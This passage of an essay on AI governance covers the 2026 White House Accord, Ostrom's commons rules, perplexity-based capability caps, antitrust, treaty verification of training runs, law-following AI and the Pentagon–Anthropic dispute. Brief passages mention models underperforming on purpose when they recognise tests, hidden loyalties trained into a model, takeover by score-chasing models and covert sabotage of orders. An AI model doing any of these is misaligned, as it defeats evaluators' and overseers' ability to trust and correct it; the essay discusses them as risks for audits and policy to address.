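Silence in an annual report doesn't prove that a company is doing nothing, and an acknowledgement may be empty. The sample also leaves out unlisted developers. Still, when a company says nothing, outsiders have no promise to hold it to. Saeri and colleagues cite a hopeful precedent, though it involved a compulsory rule. When Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers.

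### The White House Accord

The American government has so far preferred promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

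1. Controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator who checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". Görgen points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. The Speaker of the House promised "consequences" without naming any. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the government's AI task force has since told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

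In December the companies accepted the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

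Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. The board committee is a weak safeguard wherever one person controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who press him too hard. But the deadlines make a broken promise visible, and a company that has no auditor in January will have to explain why the other five signatories have one.

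### When rivals can govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a resource that any of them could ruin. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) showed that many groups had managed fisheries, pastures and canals for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check compliance by counting cows, and the official who fined a violator kept half the fine.

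Ostrom drew eight conditions from the cases that lasted. For AI, the shared resource is the margin of safety that each developer uses up by racing.

| Ostrom's condition | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Six companies signed the accord; Chinese developers are outside it |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | No common limit on what anyone may build |
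| Users can help change the rules | Developers can, but the public can't |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Separate auditors for each company, and none who inspects them all |
| Penalties that start small and grow | None |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | None |
| Governments let users organise | The White House encourages it, but antitrust law may get in the way |
| Several layers of rules for a large resource | State, national and EU rules, but no global ones |

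A planned industry body may close some of the gaps. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would set rules for reporting incidents and could, in principle, inspect members and settle disputes.

Even if developers met every condition, they would still differ from the villagers of Törbel in two ways. A villager who grazed one cow too many did little damage, so the village could start with a small fine and see whether he stopped. One badly controlled superintelligence could leave nobody to enforce the rules. The villagers also depended on the pasture they were protecting, whereas most of the people an AI disaster would harm have no say in what developers decide. A group of AI companies might therefore serve its members well and still leave everyone else to bear the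 risk.

### Agreed limits on capability

In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that rival companies might coordinate a voluntary pause. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, which The Next Web reported. Developers would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and nobody would pass it without showing adequate safeguards. The limit would then rise. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

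An agreement like this needs something to count, as Törbel counted cows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (the typical probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

"Typical" here means the geometric mean. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Under the proposal, developers might agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a test text until they had shown they could control the resulting model.

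Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections to using perplexity. It misses much of what makes a model capable, since two models may predict text equally well while only one can run a long cyberattack. It is easy to game, for instance by making a model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions.

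Kaplan's last objection is the most worrying, because Christiano fears takeover from models that have learned to chase high scores. A limit on perplexity might therefore slow the safer part of training and speed up the more dangerous part. Developers could use a set of ability tests instead, but a model that recognises a test can underperform on purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in which measure is adopted, but anyone can check these objections without trusting either company.

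### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement between competitors to delay a product looks much like the restraints of trade that the Sherman Act forbids, and it may be illegal even if the motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lower prices and lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that engineers could not decide for themselves that competition was bad for the public.

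Judges have reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI developers could likewise call an agreement a safety measure and use it to keep out a cheaper competitor or avoid paying for better safeguards.

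Each company may lawfully slow down on its own, and sharing safety research is fairly easy to defend. For a joint limit, the companies could ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would sue, or ask Congress for a narrow exemption. An exemption that let them agree on safeguards and release dates but not on prices, with a public official present, would address most of the suspicion of collusion. It would not bind Chinese developers. By Raschka's estimate, the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the leaders, so developers outside an American limit might catch up in about that time.

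### Treaties between states

Amodei thinks the strongest AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Governments have long made agreements about weapons, and the success of those agreements has depended heavily on inspection.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and lived beside one missile plant in each country to check what left it. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

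The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat, until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

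Missiles were easier to verify than germ weapons because they are large and come from a few known factories, whereas a tank that grows germs for weapons can also make vaccines. Training a frontier AI model resembles missile production, since it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power. The finished model is more like a germ, because anyone with access can copy it onto a few hard drives.

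Inspectors need to know what chips are being used for as well as how many there are. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional records of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. If a forbidden training run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, inspectors who checked only 300 chips at random would find at least one of the 1,000 about 95% of the time. This works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are and nobody can tamper with the records.

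Better algorithms would be much harder to detect. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, after two years a training run using 1/36 of the treaty's limit would produce a model that once needed the full limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and the smaller runs would be easier to hide.

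The speed of detection matters too. Inspectors who arrived six months late could still find a missile, but if they arrived after an AI training run had ended, they might find only idle chips. Visits would therefore have to be frequent or the monitoring continuous, as it was at the gates of the missile plants.

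## Limits on what governments may do with AI

Inspections, fines and treaties all need governments to enforce them. But a bad ruler could turn a government strong enough to discipline a trillion-dollar company against its own citizens, and nonplus estimates that most of the danger of control by a tiny group involves heads of government. Weakening the state would lessen that risk but let companies do more harm. Amodei concludes that neither governments nor companies can be fully trusted with AI, and that both need checks. The traditional check on a government is to divide its power among offices that can stop one another.

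### Why no office should be able to act alone

The American Constitution gives lawmaking and spending to Congress, enforcement to the president and judging disputes to the courts. James Madison, one of its main designers, argued in 1788 that the people in each branch would resist the others to protect their own power. The design therefore didn't require them to be virtuous, but it still depended on people doing the government's work, because a president's order passes through lawyers, officers and clerks, and any of them can refuse it.

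In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused and lost his job. The third in line carried out the order, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within ten months. Software that obeyed the president would have dismissed the prosecutor at once, with no resignations to cause an outcry.

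Suppose that illegally jailing an opposition leader takes five officials, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all five comply is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If AI that never refuses replaces three of them, the chance rises to 0.7^2, or 49%.

### Weapons that answer to courts and legislatures

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Amodei proposes that they should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. A court or legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority and respond to it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

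Requiring more keys to operate a shutdown switch for AI weapons makes it harder for an enemy to disable them, but also harder to stop a coup. Suppose a court, a committee of Congress and a military inspector each hold a key. Each independently has a 70% chance of using it to stop a coup and a 1% chance of losing it to a foreign enemy. If any one key stops the weapons, there is a 97% chance that a coup would be stopped and a 3% chance that an enemy could switch off the army. If two keys are needed, those chances fall to 78% and 0.03%. Neither arrangement works if the army's own engineers can disconnect the switch.

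Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons at home, including in police work. He accepts that a democracy may need them against a foreign invader but sees no justification for using them against Americans. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already keeps federal troops out of most law enforcement, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send them in during serious unrest, and a ban with a similar exception would fail when people most needed it. Drones an army bought for foreign wars could reach its own capital within hours, so the ban would need something like the off switch to back it up.

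### Surveillance and a fair defence

Since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, American police have generally needed a warrant to get long records of a phone's movements from the phone company. But government agencies can buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. Until recently, the quantity of data gave people some protection. If an analyst took a day to study one person's file, studying 260 million adults once a year would take about a million analysts. If AI could study each file for a hypothetical ten cents, the same review would cost $26 million.

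Amodei wants to close this loophole. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to do so in 2021, and the House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. Even a complete ban on buying data would still let agencies analyse data they collect themselves, such as tax returns and camera footage.

Amodei also proposes that anyone facing a prosecution, a fine or similar government action should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government used in the case. He suggests building this on existing rights to fair procedure and legal representation. If a tax office used a frontier model to search twenty years of a shopkeeper's accounts, the shopkeeper could have an equally capable model check the findings. The tax office would still have an advantage if it could afford to run a thousand copies and the shopkeeper only one, so the right would have to cover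 computing power too.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them to break it. They consider this especially important for agents that do the government's work. Such agents would restore some of the refusals that automation removes, but not all. In the example of the opposition leader, if the AI replacing three officials had a 30% chance of refusing, the president's chance of success would fall from 49% to 34%, but not back to 17%, because three copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply.

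It is hard to say who should decide what the law requires. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the CIA that it could legally waterboard prisoners. An AI that deferred to those lawyers would have accepted the waterboarding, while an AI that relied on its own reading of the law would have a power that no voter had given it. Military law offers a compromise, since soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders but are expected to follow doubtful ones. An AI could refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd and refer less obvious cases to a judge. It should refuse openly and do nothing more to resist, because an AI that secretly sabotaged orders would also be dangerous.

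Whoever trains the model could also give it a hidden exception. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend audits for secret loyalties. Inspectors could examine the training data, check that nobody had tampered with the training records, and stage situations in which the model could help someone seize power. Checking the records is important because models can recognise staged situations as tests.

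Davidson and colleagues also want several branches of government to have access to strong AI. Congress could then examine the executive's systems with equally good tools, and judges would not have to rely on the government's explanation of what its software had done. Extra copies would give spies more opportunities for theft, but without such access the executive would in effect inspect itself.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

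A dispute in 2026 tested several of these ideas. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see directly how the defence department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

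On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a supplier too dangerous for military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

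Trump accused Anthropic of "selfishness" that put American lives at risk, which is close to a charge of collective selfishness. But short-term profit is a poor explanation for Anthropic's refusal, because the company says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A reputation for principle may still be worth money in the long run.

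The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who has also threatened uncooperative AI companies with export controls. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and says Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding.

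Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so two courts heard the case. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and by then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a model the department was already using. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to the company that the two sides were "very close". Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She struck down the label under the first law and blocked the wider bans, though she accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers.

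The second law, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. In his view, Hegseth acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

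On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

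### Should a company be able to refuse an elected government?

Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" should not have a veto over the armed forces. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over its lawful military uses. People who sympathise with Anthropic's two limits might agree with him if a company forbade the army to use its AI to defend a country where the company had no customers.

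A company's refusal carries more power when there are fewer other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal delayed the department and perhaps left it with a worse system, but it didn't decide military policy. If only one company had AI good enough to defend the country, the same refusal would be a veto. A limit hidden in a model's training would be worse still, because the government couldn't negotiate over it or know that it needed another supplier.

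One company's refusal is also a weak safeguard, because a rival can do the work instead. Like Richardson's resignation, it mainly alerts the public and encourages others to refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The severity of the punishment matters because losing all business with every military contractor could ruin a company and teach its competitors to agree to whatever the department wanted. Losing a contract worth up to $200 million, by comparison, is a normal consequence of rejecting a customer's terms.

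The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage law-following AI. If shaping a model so that it may withhold some function counts as manipulation regardless of motive, a developer that trained its model to refuse illegal orders might risk the same label. The department could reply that it asked only for lawful uses. But Katsas also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", and a refusal in the field will look like such a shutdown to an officer who believes the order is legal.

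Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May. The government had already conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other such model, so Rao's point is a better argument for auditing every supplier's models than for excluding one supplier.

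A law passed by Congress would set these limits better than a contract, because it would bind every supplier and the president, and voters could change it. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Until such a law exists, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" allows whatever Congress has not yet forbidden.

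### Do constitutional limits hold under pressure?

Presidential term limits are a good test of whether law restrains governments because everyone knows when they apply. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg, Horley and colleagues studied 234 leaders in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in power. They generally tried to appear to respect the constitution, most often by seeking to amend it. Others persuaded a court to reinterpret the limit or installed a loyal successor. Courts rarely stopped these attempts, and those that failed usually did so because of widespread popular resistance.

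The two-thirds who did not try may have respected the limit, or may have been too unpopular or tired to continue, so the study can't show how much the limit achieved. But it suggests that a written rule works mainly by showing people when to resist. Protests often succeed because soldiers hesitate to shoot and officials change sides, so the off switches and audits need to be in place before automation takes away soldiers' and officials' power to refuse.

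### Would restraint help autocracies?

An autocracy has no independent court that could switch off its drones. If those drones can attack at once while a democracy's must wait for permission, the democracy might lose a war and, with it, its constitution. Amodei takes this danger seriously because he thinks a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind could be like a fight between Marines from the Second World War and medieval swordsmen.

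Some limits would hinder a military much less than others in a war. A ban on using drones to police American cities would still allow their use against enemy warships, and requiring a warrant for Americans' data does little to hinder spying on foreign generals. Requiring human approval is a greater handicap because it takes time. If a person had to approve every shot, a faster enemy might win, but approving a mission and its targets in advance would keep a human decision with less delay.

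A government that refuses to accept limits can also lose useful technology. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", then gave up the whole model because he could not have two uses of it. He may have thought this was worth it to deter other suppliers from setting terms. But news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, which suggests that parts of the government still found the company's technology too useful to abandon.

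Amodei says democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rejects domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, but would let democracies use AI to win an information war against autocracies. The Decoder doubts that democracies will keep to these limits, because defence agencies get Claude through partners including Palantir, which also helps American immigration officers track down migrants.

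He also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and require every member to reject AI-powered repression. A government that spied on its whole population would lose access to the best hardware, so restraint would bring a military advantage. The coalition could enforce this rule against a small member, but it could hardly expel the United States, which has most of the world's new AI computing capacity.
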